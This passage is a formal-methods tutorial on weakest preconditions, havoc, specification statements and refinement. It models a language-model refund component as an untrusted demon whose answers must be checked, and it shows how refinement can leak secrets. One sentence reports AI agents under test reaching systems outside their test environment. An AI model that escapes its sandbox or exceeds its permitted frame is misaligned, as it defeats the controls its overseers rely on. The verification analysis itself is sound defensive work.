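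Demonic choice can depend on values the component never receives, which matters when a program relies on a secret. Suppose the shop draws a random six-digit code c, does not send it to the component, and wants r ≠ c after the call. The weakest precondition is false, because whatever c is, the component might return r = c. A component that knows nothing about c would return it about once in a million calls. To prove that, we would need a calculus that handles probabilities and prevents the choice of r from depending on c. Predicate transformers do neither, so a proof of this kind can't rely on c being secret.

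The angel sees the whole state too, so a programmer can use a winning strategy only if the program can read the variables the strategy depends on. The shop's program can read both r and balance, so its test is a strategy it can carry out.

### Why plan for the worst

Back and von Wright argue for planning for the worst because we cannot influence the other agent's choices and we want to be certain of reaching the postcondition. If one possible answer leads to failure and we cannot prevent that answer, success isn't certain.

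The argument needs only the premise that our influence doesn't remove any option. The stronger premise that we have no influence looks false for a language model, since the shop writes the prompt. An instruction never to refund more than 20 may make an answer of 40 rare, but 40 remains possible. If the shop could make 40 impossible, the contract should omit it, and we would plan for the worst of the remaining answers.

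The shop decides whether to demand certainty. Doing so seems reasonable when the risk is an overdrawn account. But if the shop only wants most customers to get a sensible refund, planning for the worst answer would make it reject almost any model.

Back and von Wright also assume that the other agent keeps to the contract, so "worst" means the worst *permitted* choice. The demon may return 10,000, but it may not write to the balance, because the contract lets it change only r.

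We can treat a payment server or a language model as a demon even though neither aims to ruin the shop. Back and von Wright's demon may simply have other priorities, and wp is the same whether or not the demon is hostile, because it depends on which options are available and not on why an agent takes one.

Demonic choice often has no motive behind it, as when a component is deterministic but its inner workings are hidden. Mamouras gives an even simpler example. Suppose we know only whether an integer x is negative, zero or positive. If x is negative, then after x := x + 1 it may still be negative or may have become zero, and we can't tell which. If we reason only from the sign of x, we have to prove the program correct for both results.

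The objection is stronger when we know what the other agent wants. In *Semi-Competitive Differential Game Logic* (2025), a logic for games that include continuous motion, Demon has his own goals, which affect what Angel can achieve. Suppose another agent chooses between x := x + 1 and x := x + 2, starting from x = 0, and we know that it wants x to be as large as possible. It will add 2, giving x = 2, although the weakest precondition for x = 2 is false. To reason this way, we have to know the agent's goal and that the agent reliably acts on it.

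An angelic choice succeeds whenever any option does. An agent that shares our goal can make such choices, but a language model trained to be helpful does not meet that standard, because it sometimes returns a bad number when a good one was available.

### Wrong answers and endless runs

So far the demon has won mostly by steering the program into a bad final state. It can also win by keeping the program from ever finishing, since Back and von Wright count an endless run as a breach by our agent. Some descriptions of demonic choice mention only this, and define it as choice that favours an endless run wherever one is possible. The rule for demonic choice explains why:

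wp(S ⊓ abort, R) = wp(S, R) ∧ false = false.

The result is the same as for abort alone, so it looks as if the demon always picks abort. In fact it has no reason to prefer an endless run to a wrong answer, since it wins with either. The angel, by contrast, avoids the endless run:

wp(S ⊔ abort, R) = wp(S, R) ∨ false = wp(S, R).

*Angelic Processes* reports a remark by Nigel Ward and Ian Hayes that the angel of the refinement calculus can "look ahead" to avoid endless runs. Floyd's choice points cannot, because a backtracking program that enters an endless branch never returns to try another.

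Under partial correctness, which Mamouras uses, the angel wins automatically if the program never ends. The demon therefore gains nothing from an endless run, but it still tries to reach the worst final state.

The terms "angelic" and "demonic" can mislead, because *The algebra of non-deterministic programs* (2020) uses "angelic" for operations that go with partial correctness and "demonic" for those that go with total correctness. In that paper, the terms distinguish two ways of treating a possible endless run.

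## Havoc and the specification statement: writing down an external call

The assignment rule does not fit the refund program's first statement, r := ask(prompt). The rule replaces r in the postcondition with the expression on the right, so that expression must have a single value. ask(prompt) has one only if we treat ask as a fixed function, which is a different model of the call. Dijkstra and Scholten (1990), in *Predicate Calculus and Program Semantics*, do not allow a variable to be assigned an expression with several values, such as ±p. They want wp(S, R) to be one definite condition even when S is nondeterministic, so they keep nondeterminism in statements and out of expressions. For an external call, we need the havoc statement.

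### An arbitrary value

The statement *havoc* x gives x an arbitrary value, which the demon chooses:

wp(havoc x, R) = for all x: R.

In Back and von Wright's notation this is the demonic update [x := x' | b] with true for b, so that nothing limits the new value. It is also the infinite form of S ⊓ T. The rule for two assignments joins two conditions with "and", and "for all" joins one condition for every value that x can have. For whole numbers x and y:

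- wp(havoc x, x ≥ 0) = false, because the demon can pick −1.
- wp(havoc x, x² ≥ 0) = true, because every choice satisfies it.
- wp(havoc x, y ≥ 0) = (y ≥ 0), because y keeps its value.
- wp(havoc x, x·y = 0) = (y = 0), because only y = 0 works for every x.

None of these results depends on the value x had before. A programmer who has just proved x = 5 can't use that fact after havoc x. *Theory*, a page of University of Washington course notes, therefore describes the statement as forgetting what we knew about x. The notes recommend havoc for a sensor reading, a network response or a user's input. They also point out that a function's parameters behave as if a havoc had set them, since a caller could pass anything.

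Dijkstra and Scholten's own havoc takes no variable. It can change the entire state arbitrarily and is guaranteed only to terminate. Its weakest precondition for R is true if R holds in every possible state and false otherwise. They remark that most commercial programming languages don't deliberately include such a statement, but they find it useful for constructing counter-examples. They write "assign to n an arbitrary natural number" separately, as an alternative statement with infinitely many branches, n := 0, n := 1 and so on. After that statement, n is certain to be at most *some* number, but no particular number is guaranteed to be an upper bound.

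In Boogie, an intermediate language for verifiers, the havoc statement takes a list of variables and sets each to a value that is "blindly chosen, demonically chosen" (Leino, 2016, *Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software*).

Both versions always terminate, so wp(havoc r, true) = true, and by writing the call as havoc r we still assume that ask returns a value. For a server that may never reply, we would have to write havoc r ⊓ abort, which guarantees no postcondition.

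### Assertions and assumptions

Usually the programmer knows a little more about a component than "anything may come back", and the component may expect something in return. Two statements express this. An *assertion*, assert g, marks a condition that we must prove at that point, and if g is false there, the program has failed. An *assumption*, assume g, marks a condition that we take for granted, and we leave runs in which g is false out of the proof. Their rules are

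wp(assert g, R) = g ∧ R

wp(assume g, R) = (g ⇒ R).

When g is true, both statements do nothing. Let g be x > 0 and let R be x ≠ 0:

- wp(assert x > 0, x ≠ 0) = (x > 0 ∧ x ≠ 0) = (x > 0)
- wp(assume x > 0, x ≠ 0) = (x > 0 ⇒ x ≠ 0) = true

The assertion fails from x = −3, even though −3 satisfies the postcondition. With the assumption, every initial state counts as safe, including x = 0, which violates the postcondition. In contract terms, our agent breaches the contract when an assertion is false, and the other agent breaches it when an assumption is false.

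A mistaken assumption is harder to notice than a mistaken assertion. If a verifier finds an input that violates an assertion, it reports that input as a counterexample. It reports nothing for an input that violates an assumption, because it excludes such inputs from the check.

The assert and assume statements direct the proof, not the machine, whereas the test in the refund program is ordinary code that runs after every call. Morgan and colleagues derive assume by letting one of Dijkstra's guarded commands stand alone, outside any if. A lone B → S has the weakest precondition B ⇒ wp(S, R), so B → skip is the same as assume B.

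The position of these statements relative to a havoc matters. Suppose we trust the model to answer with a number from 0 to 20:

- wp(havoc r; assume 0 ≤ r ≤ 20, R) = for all r: (0 ≤ r ≤ 20 ⇒ R)
- wp(assume 0 ≤ r ≤ 20; havoc r, R) = (0 ≤ r ≤ 20 ⇒ for all r: R)
- wp(havoc r; assert 0 ≤ r ≤ 20, R) = for all r: (0 ≤ r ≤ 20 ∧ R) = false

The first line is the one we want, because it requires R to hold for the answers from 0 to 20. The second constrains only the old value of r, which the havoc then overwrites, so the answer could still be anything. The third requires the shop to prove that the model's answer will be in that range, which it can't do. Slides from ETH Zurich call havoc followed by assume "assign such that". Their example, havoc x; assume x·x = 169, sets x to 13 or −13.

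### Morgan's specification statement

Morgan designed his specification statement for code that nobody has written yet. It also works for an external call, which runs code that somebody else wrote and we can't see. The notation comes in three forms.

The simplest is [pre, post]. If pre is true at the start, the statement ends in a state satisfying post, and on the way it may change any variable. With v for the list of all program variables,

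wp([pre, post], R) = pre ∧ (for all v: post ⇒ R).

The demon may pick any final state that satisfies post, so R must be true in every such state. If x is the only variable, [true, x = 1] has the weakest precondition "for all x: x = 1 ⇒ R", which is R with 1 in place of x. The assignment x := 1 has the same weakest precondition, so the two statements mean the same.

The second form adds a *frame*, the list w of variables that the statement may change:

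wp(w:[pre, post], R) = pre ∧ (for all w: post ⇒ R).

Only the list after "for all" is different, but Morgan gives a small example in which it changes the weakest precondition. The statement x:[true, x = y] must make x equal to y without changing y, so it is x := y. The statement x, y:[true, x = y] can copy x into y, copy y into x, or set both to some third number. If y is 5 at the start and we want y = 5 at the end, the first statement succeeds, but the weakest precondition of the second is false.

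In the third form, post can also refer to initial values, which carry the subscript 0. Inside post, balance₀ is the balance before the statement and balance is the balance after it. The last line of the refund program becomes

balance:[true, balance = balance₀ − pay].

We calculate its weakest precondition with the same formula as before, then remove the subscripts, because the result describes the initial state, where balance and balance₀ are equal. For the postcondition balance ≥ 0, the formula gives balance₀ − pay ≥ 0. Removing the subscript gives balance − pay ≥ 0, the same condition the assignment rule gave earlier.

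Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock, in *Refinement*, have an example that uses all of these features:

s, r:[e ∉ s, s = s₀ ∪ {e} ∧ r = "Okay"].

The statement adds a new element e to the set s and stores a success message in r. Its precondition is that e is not already in s. If the caller violates this precondition, the statement guarantees nothing, not even that it will terminate.

Morgan also allows the programmer to omit pre, in which case the precondition is that some value of w satisfies post. For instance, the statement m:[l ≤ m ≤ h] picks a number between l and h, and its unwritten precondition is l ≤ h. This default excludes the case where no value satisfies post, which would make "for all w: post ⇒ R" true for every R.

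Several statements we already have are specification statements. If the frame is empty, there is no variable to quantify over, and the formula simplifies to pre ∧ (post ⇒ R).

| Statement | As a specification statement | Weakest precondition for R |
|---|---|---|
| skip | :[true, true] | R |
| assert g | :[g, true] | g ∧ R |
| assume g | :[true, g] | g ⇒ R |
| havoc x | x:[true, true] | for all x: R |
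| abort | :[false, true] | false |

### Assert, havoc, assume

We can also go the other way and build the specification statement out of three of these pieces. Consider

```
assert pre; havoc w; assume post
```

and work backwards from R. The assumption turns R into post ⇒ R. The havoc puts "for all w" in front of it, and the assertion adds pre:

wp(assert pre; havoc w; assume post, R)
= wp(assert pre; havoc w, post ⇒ R)
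= wp(assert pre, for all w: post ⇒ R)
= pre ∧ (for all w: post ⇒ R).

This is Morgan's formula, so the three statements together mean the same as w:[pre, post]. If post mentions initial values, we must save them with a fourth statement, w₀ := w, just before the havoc. The assignment rule then replaces w₀ by w, which is how the third form removes subscripts.

Morgan traces the formula, which verifiers still use for procedure calls, to a rule of Hoare's for such calls. He says his own contribution was to detach the formula from them.

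In Boogie, a procedure has a contract with three kinds of clause: "requires" for its precondition, "modifies" for the global variables it may change, and "ensures" for its postcondition. Leino replaces each call by these steps:

1. Store the arguments in fresh variables.
2. Assert the precondition.
3. Save the old values of the variables in the modifies clause.
4. Havoc those variables and the variables for the results.
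5. Assume the postcondition.
6. Copy the results into the caller's variables.

Suppose the provider of ask rejects empty prompts and promises nothing about its answer. The call r := ask(prompt) then becomes

```
p := prompt;
assert p ≠ "";
havoc a;
assume true;
r := a
```

There is nothing to save in step 3, because the contract has no modifies clause. Working backwards from R, we get

prompt ≠ "" ∧ (for all a: R with a in place of r).

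The second part is "for all r: R" with the bound variable renamed. The call is therefore equivalent to havoc r plus the obligation to send a non-empty prompt. The prompt's content otherwise has no effect on the formula.

According to Microsoft Research's *Boogie*, developers have built verifiers for C, Spec#, Chalice and Dafny on top of the Boogie language, so many programmers rely on this treatment of calls without seeing a havoc statement. Because the caller's proof uses only the procedure's contract, the procedure's owner can rewrite its code without breaking that proof, as long as the new code satisfies the contract.

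When Boogie verifies the procedure itself, it assumes the precondition that the caller asserted and checks that the code establishes the postcondition that the caller assumed. With an external call, the shop can verify only the caller's side. Whatever it assumes after the havoc remains unproved unless the provider has done its own proof.

### The refund program, with and without its check

With havoc in place of the call, and the second line written with guards, the refund program is

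```
havoc r;
if 0 ≤ r ≤ min(cap, balance) → pay := r
▯  ¬(0 ≤ r ≤ min(cap, balance)) → pay := 0
fi;
balance := balance − pay
```

The two guards can't both be true, and Dijkstra and Scholten prove that an alternative statement with such guards is deterministic if its branches are. So havoc r is the only source of nondeterminism in the program. The postcondition is still balance ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ pay ≤ cap. Let m be min(cap, balance).

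As calculated earlier, the last line turns the postcondition into 0 ≤ pay ≤ m, and the second line turns that into 0 ≤ m. The havoc gives "for all r, 0 ≤ m", which is equivalent to 0 ≤ m because r doesn't occur in 0 ≤ m. The weakest precondition is therefore balance ≥ 0 ∧ cap ≥ 0, as before.

Now remove the check, so that the second line is just pay := r. The last line still gives 0 ≤ pay ≤ m, the second line now gives 0 ≤ r ≤ m, and the havoc gives

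for all r: 0 ≤ r ≤ m.

This is false for every m, since r = −1 and r = m + 1 both violate it. The weakest precondition is therefore false in every initial state, even if the shop puts a million into the account and raises the cap to match.

The version with the slip, which compares r with cap alone, falls between these two. Its second line gives (0 ≤ r ≤ cap ⇒ 0 ≤ r ≤ m) ∧ (¬(0 ≤ r ≤ cap) ⇒ 0 ≤ m), and the havoc requires this to hold for every r. If cap is not negative, the strictest case is r = cap, which requires cap ≤ balance. If cap is negative, no r passes the test, so the program pays 0, which is more than the cap. The weakest precondition is therefore 0 ≤ cap ≤ balance.

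| Second line | Weakest precondition |
|---|---|
| compares r with cap and balance | balance ≥ 0 ∧ cap ≥ 0 |
| compares r with cap only | 0 ≤ cap ≤ balance |
| pay := r | false |

With a balance of 100 and a cap of 50, the faulty version is safe at first. But two refunds of 50 bring the balance down to 0, so the weakest precondition no longer holds when the third complaint arrives. The correct version's postcondition implies its precondition, so the shop can run it on one complaint after another.

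The verdict on the unchecked version may seem too harsh, since a decent model might never return a bad number. This complaint is familiar to programmers who use verifiers. In *Angelic Verification*, Das, Lahiri and colleagues give a small program with unknown inputs and two library procedures whose code is missing. A verifier that allows for every value reports a possible failure at all five of the program's assertions, but they count only one as a definite bug. Their tool reports a failure only if no acceptable assumption about the unknown values would prevent it.

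For the shop, such an assumption might be that answers lie between 0 and 20. The first line becomes r:[true, 0 ≤ r ≤ 20], and the unchecked program then has the weakest precondition

for all r: (0 ≤ r ≤ 20 ⇒ 0 ≤ r ≤ m) = (20 ≤ m),

so a balance and a cap of at least 20 are enough. The proof is short and correct, and it is worth exactly as much as the shop's reasons for believing in the 20. The version with the check needs no such belief about r.

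### The frame

The statement `havoc r` means that the call may give `r` any value but leaves `balance`, `cap`, `pay` and `prompt` unchanged. The second part is by far the stronger claim about the component, and we make it only implicitly, by omitting those four variables from the statement.

If the call may change every variable, it is Dijkstra and Scholten's havoc, which can leave the whole state with any values. The second line of the refund program needs balance ≥ 0 ∧ cap ≥ 0. Havoc can make either variable negative, whatever the starting state, so the weakest precondition is false even though the program still checks r against the balance. That check is useful only if the balance is sound when the comparison happens.

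In ordinary programs, a frame that is too large is mostly a nuisance. In an example from *Frame Conditions (Modifies Clauses)*, a page by the LARA research group in Lausanne, a program has variables x, y and z and a procedure that adds 1 to y. The program sets x to 2, calls the procedure and asserts x = 2. If the encoding of the call havocs all three variables and then assumes only that y has grown by 1, the assertion fails because x may no longer be 2. The programmer could add x = x₀ and z = z₀ to the postcondition, but would have to extend that list every time somebody added a variable to the program. The clause "modifies y" has the same effect and doesn't need those updates.

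So a frame is an assumption in compact notation. We could replace havoc r by a havoc of every variable, followed by the assumption that all except r have their old values. Leino's translation of Dafny works much like this. It keeps the program's entire memory in one variable, and a call havocs that variable. The translation then assumes that every object that existed before the call and isn't listed in the modifies clause has kept its contents.

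Dafny and Boogie can make this assumption because they check it elsewhere. Boogie rejects a procedure if its code assigns to a global variable that is not in the modifies clause. An external call has no code to compare with the clause, so nothing checks the frame the programmer wrote. The same is true of the missing library procedures in Das and colleagues' example. Their tool models each one as returning any value but never writing to the program's memory, which a real C library can do.

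Suppose the frame is wrong because the provider has added a feature that lets the model pay a goodwill credit straight out of the refund account. The shop's three lines are unchanged. Initially, balance = 30 and cap = 50. During the call, the model pays out a credit of 40, which leaves the balance at −10, and then returns 20. The second line compares 20 with min(50, −10), the test fails, and pay becomes 0. The program ends with the account overdrawn by 10, although the initial state satisfied the precondition.

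There is no mistake in the proof. It is a valid proof about a program that begins with havoc r, and the shop is now running one that begins with havoc r, balance. For that program the last step of the calculation is

for all r, balance: (balance ≥ 0 ∧ cap ≥ 0) = false.

One missing variable makes the difference between a program that is safe from every sensible initial state and one that is safe from none. Testing more answers would not have helped, because 20 is a good answer.

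The shop can keep the new feature if it can limit what the component does to the balance. Suppose the account's own software refuses any credit larger than the balance. Then the call is

r, balance:[balance ≥ 0, 0 ≤ balance ≤ balance₀],

and its weakest precondition for balance ≥ 0 ∧ cap ≥ 0 is

balance ≥ 0 ∧ (for all r, b: 0 ≤ b ≤ balance ⇒ b ≥ 0 ∧ cap ≥ 0),

where b is the balance after the call. This simplifies to balance ≥ 0 ∧ cap ≥ 0, the same condition as at first, and the account is safe again. The cap has lost some of its meaning, though. The variable pay records only what the third line pays, so a customer could get a credit of 30 from the model and then more from the program, and 0 ≤ pay ≤ cap would still hold.

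Some effects don't fit into a frame, because a component may delete a file or send a message for which the program has no variable. To include such an effect, the programmer first has to think of it and name it. If the program runs the returned text as code, that code can write to anything the program can.

In practice, a frame holds because something outside the program enforces it. For example, the component may run on another machine that receives a prompt, sends back text and has no password for the account. The proof then depends on network rules and permissions that the three lines don't mention, and these can fail. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how AI agents under test at the company reached systems outside the test in July 2026, so any frame that listed only the test's own variables was wrong.

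## Refinement: from an arbitrary answer to an actual component

The proofs so far are about a program that contains havoc r, but the shop runs a program that calls one particular language model. That model's answers follow some pattern rather than being arbitrary numbers, and next month's version may follow a different pattern. To apply the proofs to the running program, we need to know when replacing one statement with another preserves everything we have proved.

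### When one program can replace another

A program Q *refines* a program P, written P ⊑ Q, if Q satisfies every specification that P satisfies. Morgan and colleagues define this with weakest preconditions:

P ⊑ Q if, for every postcondition R, wp(P, R) ⇒ wp(Q, R) in every state.

So wherever P guarantees R, Q guarantees it too. If we proved pre ⇒ wp(P, post), then pre ⇒ wp(Q, post) follows.

In their example, both programs divide a whole number x by 2 or by 3. Write 2|x for "2 divides x exactly", and div for division that drops the remainder. P is

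```
if 2|x → x := x div 2
▯  3|x → x := x div 3
fi
```

and Q is

```
if 2|x    → x := x div 2
▯  ¬(2|x) → x := x div 3
fi
```

With R(e) for R with e in place of x, the rule for the alternative statement gives

wp(P, R) = (2|x ∨ 3|x) ∧ (2|x ⇒ R(x div 2)) ∧ (3|x ⇒ R(x div 3))

wp(Q, R) = (2|x ⇒ R(x div 2)) ∧ (¬(2|x) ⇒ R(x div 3)).

Suppose wp(P, R) is true. If 2 divides x, then R(x div 2) holds, which is all wp(Q, R) requires in that case. If 2 does not divide x, then 3 must divide it, so R(x div 3) holds, which is again all wp(Q, R) requires. Therefore P ⊑ Q.

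| x at the start | P ends with | Q ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 or 2 | 3 |
| 7 | (aborts) | 2 |

Unlike P, Q has only one possible result from x = 6 and does not fail from x = 7. Its result for 7 makes no sense as an answer, but P guarantees nothing for 7, so any behaviour is allowed there. P does not refine Q, because from x = 6 Q guarantees x = 3 and P does not.

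Hoare and He (1985), in *The Weakest Prespecification*, describe refinement as inclusion between sets of behaviours. The refined program does only what the original could have done, though the original may also do other things. For total correctness, we must add that the refined program can do anything where the original might never terminate.

Cavalcanti and colleagues give another test for refinement, which is that P ⊑ Q exactly when P ⊓ Q = P. In other words, the demon gains nothing from being allowed to run Q instead of P. The proof, which they leave as an exercise, uses the fact that wp(P ⊓ Q, R) = wp(P, R) ∧ wp(Q, R). This conjunction equals wp(P, R) for every R exactly when wp(P, R) implies wp(Q, R) for every R.

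Refinement is transitive, meaning that if P ⊑ Q and Q ⊑ S, then P ⊑ S. Back used this to justify developing a program in steps: if every version refines the one before it, the last version refines the specification. A short chain for the shop's first line is

havoc r ⊑ r:[true, 0 ≤ r ≤ 20] ⊑ r := 20.

Every program refines abort, which is at the bottom of the order, and at the top is a statement that nothing executable implements.

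Two of Cavalcanti and colleagues' laws let us refine a specification statement by weakening its precondition or strengthening its postcondition. For example, one of their statements adds a new element e to a set s. A refined version also accepts an e already in s, in which case it leaves s unchanged and reports "AlreadyMember". This doesn't affect callers that only add new elements. Similarly, a provider that stops rejecting empty prompts has refined its service.

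### Refining a part refines the whole

The call to the model is one statement in a longer program, so we also need to know what happens to the whole when we replace a part. Let F(P) be a program that contains P, and let F(Q) be the same program with Q in that place. Morgan and colleagues prove that

if P ⊑ Q, then F(P) ⊑ F(Q).

They describe program constructors with this property as *monotonic*. The proof goes through the ways of building a program one at a time. If another statement T comes after the part we replace, then

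wp(P; T, R) = wp(P, wp(T, R)) ⇒ wp(Q, wp(T, R)) = wp(Q; T, R).

The middle step applies the definition of refinement to the postcondition wp(T, R). The definition has to cover every R, not just the one the shop cares about, because the rest of the program creates new postconditions for the part. For example, r := 20 and r := 40 both guarantee r ≥ 0. But if the next statement is balance := balance − r and we want balance ≥ 0 afterward, the first program needs a starting balance of at least 20 and the second needs at least 40.

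If T comes first, we need wp(T, wp(P, R)) ⇒ wp(T, wp(Q, R)), which follows from Dijkstra's monotonicity property because wp(P, R) implies wp(Q, R). In an alternative statement, replacing P with Q changes "B ⇒ wp(P, R)" to "B ⇒ wp(Q, R)", which is no harder to satisfy. Morgan and colleagues' theorem also covers loops.

This fails for some language constructs. Cavalcanti and colleagues mention private attributes in object-oriented languages. An improved class may lack some of the old one's private attributes, so surrounding code that refers to them can break. The replacement argument requires the surrounding program to use the component only in ways that its specification describes.

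### Meeting a specification

We still need to show that a real component refines the statement we used in the proof. We can't check every postcondition, but a second theorem of Morgan and colleagues shows that checking one is enough.

Take a frame w, a precondition pre and a postcondition post. A component C meets this specification if, from every state satisfying pre, it is certain to end with post true and all variables outside w unchanged. The theorem is that C meets the specification exactly when

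w:[pre, post] ⊑ C.

One direction is easy. The specification statement itself meets the specification, and anything that refines it satisfies whatever it satisfies.

For the other direction, suppose C meets the specification. Take any postcondition R and any initial state in which the specification statement guarantees R. By Morgan's formula, pre is true in that state, and R is true in every state that satisfies post and differs from the initial state only in w. Since C is certain to end in one of those states, C guarantees R too.

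The specification statement is therefore the least refined program that meets the specification. If we prove the surrounding program correct with this statement in it, the program remains correct when we replace the statement with any component that meets the specification. Back and von Wright treat correctness as a special case of refinement, in which a program refines a specification.

Morgan and colleagues apply this to a small database module. Its public part specifies a procedure that finds a position i at which the value v occurs in an array a, assuming that v occurs somewhere. Its hidden part searches from the start:

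```
i := 0; do a[i] ≠ v → i := i + 1 od
```

The loop between do and od repeats as long as its guard is true. Suppose someone rewrites the module to search from the other end. If v occurs at positions 3 and 8, the old code returns 3 and the new code returns 8. Neither version refines the other, since each guarantees a result that the other doesn't. But both refine the specification, so a caller who relied only on the specification doesn't need to recheck anything.

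### Changing the model

The statement havoc r is r:[true, true]. By the theorem, a component C refines it exactly when C is certain to terminate from every initial state and changes no variable except r. Because r holds a whole number, C must produce a whole number, but that number doesn't have to be a correct answer.

Let F(havoc r) be the refund program with havoc in its first line, let F(C) be the same program with the real component, and let post be the shop's postcondition. The whole argument is then:

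1. We have calculated that balance ≥ 0 ∧ cap ≥ 0 ⇒ wp(F(havoc r), post).
2. The component returns, stays within the frame and yields a whole number, so havoc r ⊑ C.
3. Replacing a part refines the whole, so F(havoc r) ⊑ F(C).
4. Therefore balance ≥ 0 ∧ cap ≥ 0 ⇒ wp(F(C), post).

When the provider releases a new version D, the shop has to check only step 2 again. D doesn't have to refine C, and it almost certainly won't. If C answers 20 to some complaint and D answers 25, neither refines the other. If the shop had proved its program correct for C's particular answers, it would have to redo the proof, but a proof for havoc doesn't use those answers.

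An upgrade can still break step 2. If the new version sometimes replies "about twenty", and the code that turns text into a number stops with an error, the call no longer returns a value. If the new version can pay goodwill credits out of the refund account, as in the earlier example, it no longer stays within the frame. The component may still log every complaint or learn from earlier ones, because the shop's program has no variable for the component's memory and the postcondition therefore cannot mention it.

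### When the proof fails

The argument also has a converse: if the weakest precondition with havoc is false in some initial state, some component defeats the program from that state. Let T be the part of the refund program after the call. Then

wp(havoc r; T, R) = for all r: wp(T, R).

If this is false, there is a number v such that T isn't guaranteed to establish R when started with r = v. The statement r := v returns, changes only r and yields a whole number, so it is a permitted component. Havoc is therefore no stricter than it has to be, because a weaker precondition would be wrong for at least one permitted component.

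If the program calls the component more than once, the counterexample is a sequence of answers. For the faulty refund program with a balance of 100 and a cap of 50, the answers 50, 50 and 1 leave the balance at −1. A tester can reproduce the failure with a stub that returns those three numbers in order. If the program makes choices of its own, the failure may also depend on those choices.

This means that *some* permitted component makes the program fail, but the shop's model may not. For example, a component that always answers 0 never overdraws the account, even with the faulty test. The converse is also about whether the program is correct, not whether a verifier can prove it correct. If a verifier fails to find a proof, there may still be no bad sequence of answers.

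### A secret that refinement gives away

Suppose the shop keeps a secret bit h for each customer, set to 1 if the customer is under investigation for fraud. The prompt includes h, because the model might need it, and the customer sees the answer r. To keep the example small, let r also be 0 or 1.

The statement havoc r seems to keep the secret, since r may be 0 or 1 whatever h is. But

havoc r ⊑ r := h,

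because "for all r: R" implies R with h in place of r. The component that simply returns h therefore satisfies every pre- and postcondition that havoc r satisfies. It returns, it stays within the frame and it yields a bit. The account is as safe as before, and every customer can now read off whether the shop suspects them.

The postcondition r ≠ h excludes this component, but it allows r := 1 − h, which reveals just as much, and it also excludes r := 0, which reveals nothing. No other postcondition does better, as three small programs show.

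| Program | r when h = 0 | r when h = 1 | Does r reveal h? |
|---|---|---|---|
| r := 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| r := 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| r := h | 0 | 1 | yes |

A reasonable postcondition should accept r := 0 and r := 1, which reveal nothing. It must therefore be true when h and r are both 0, a possible final state of the first program, and when they are both 1, a possible final state of the second. These are the only two final states of r := h, so the postcondition accepts that program as well.

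A postcondition applies to one run at a time, and no single run of r := h reveals the leak. We can see it only by comparing the values of r in two runs that start with different values of h.

Havoc was too pessimistic about the shop's secret six-digit code, because the demon could always guess it, but here it is too optimistic. In both cases the weakest precondition captures which values are possible, but not what they depend on.

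Morgan (2006), in *The Shadow Knows*, calls this the Refinement Paradox and traces it to a 1988 paper by J. Jacob on security specifications. Graham-Cumming and Sanders (1991), in *On the refinement of non-interference*, described it as already known that functional refinement does not preserve security. They proposed a way to specify security properties and a method that preserves them. Mantel (2001) similarly used special refinement operators, which preserve restrictions on information flow as well as ordinary properties.

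### Properties of several runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of which properties survive refinement. It describes a run by its *trace*, the sequence of states the run passes through, and a system by the set of all its traces. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all the system's traces are in the set. "The system never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, because we can check each run separately.

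A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, so whether one trace is acceptable may depend on which other traces the system has. Secrecy is a hyperproperty, and so are some requirements unrelated to secrecy, such as Clarkson and Schneider's example of a mean response time of at most one second over all runs. In that example, a slow run is acceptable if enough fast runs balance it.

If refinement removes traces and adds none, it can't violate a trace property, since every remaining trace was acceptable before. But it can violate a hyperproperty. Removing the fast runs raises the mean running time, and removing the runs of havoc r in which r differs from h exposes the secret h, because r then always equals h. Clarkson and Schneider conclude that refinement is safe for exactly those hyperproperties that are *subset-closed*, meaning that if a system satisfies one, so does every system with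 only some of its traces.

Whether secrecy survives therefore depends on how we define it. They discuss two definitions that give different results for our example:

- *Generalized noninterference* requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the publicly visible events of the other. Havoc r satisfies this, because all four combinations of h and r are possible. It isn't subset-closed, since a refinement can remove the third run, and r := h does so.
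- *Observational determinism* requires that if two runs start in states that look the same to the observer, they continue to look the same. This is subset-closed, so it survives refinement. But havoc r violates it, because r may be 0 in one run and 1 in the next.

Neither definition lets us prove a result for havoc r and carry it over to the real component, as we did for correctness. We can prove generalized noninterference for havoc r, but it doesn't carry over. Observational determinism would carry over, but we can't prove it for havoc r.

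The shop could require *every* refinement of havoc r to keep the secret. Then havoc r fails the requirement, because r := h is one of its refinements. That seems right for a component that receives h, because nothing in the contract prevents it from returning h, and an instruction in the prompt to keep h confidential doesn't change the contract.

### Refinement that preserves ignorance

Morgan keeps nondeterministic programs and changes the refinement order instead. He divides the variables into visible and hidden ones and imagines an observer who knows the program text, sees every value the visible variables take, and tries to work out the hidden values. A refinement must not let this observer learn more about the hidden values than the original program does.

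To make that precise, he adds a third variable H, the *shadow* of h, which is the set of all values h could have as far as the observer can tell. Suppose h is 0 or 1 and the observer knows nothing more, so H = {0, 1}. After havoc r, H is still {0, 1}. After r := h, the observer can rule out every value that would have produced a different r, so H contains only the actual value of h.

For Q to refine P in the new order, each outcome of Q must match an outcome of P with the same values of r and h, and every value in P's shadow must also be in Q's. The observer may therefore know less after Q than after P, but not more. The component r := 0 still refines havoc r, but r := h doesn't.

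The same result comes out of weakest preconditions if postconditions can mention ignorance. Write possible(h = c) for "the observer cannot rule out that h is c". Morgan's rules give

wp(havoc r, possible(h = c)) = possible(h = c)

wp(r := h, possible(h = c)) = (h = c).

If h is 0 and the observer considers both values possible, then for c = 1 the first condition is true and the second is false. So wp(havoc r, R) no longer implies wp(r := h, R) for every R. The refinement therefore fails under the same definition as before, because R can now be chosen from a larger set of postconditions.

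Morgan didn't want to lose more than this. He required the new order to keep every refinement that involves only visible variables, and every rearrangement that is valid whatever the rearranged statements do. These requirements have a consequence that many people wouldn't expect. Consider r := h; r := 0, which overwrites the leaked value. The ordinary laws give

r := h; r := 0; havoc r
= r := h; havoc r
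⊑ r := h; skip
= r := h.

The last program reveals h, so the first must already have revealed it, and havoc r can't be the source because it doesn't involve h. Morgan's observer therefore remembers every value r has had. That is appropriate if the customer watches the answer arrive on the screen, but too strict if the customer sees only the final amount.

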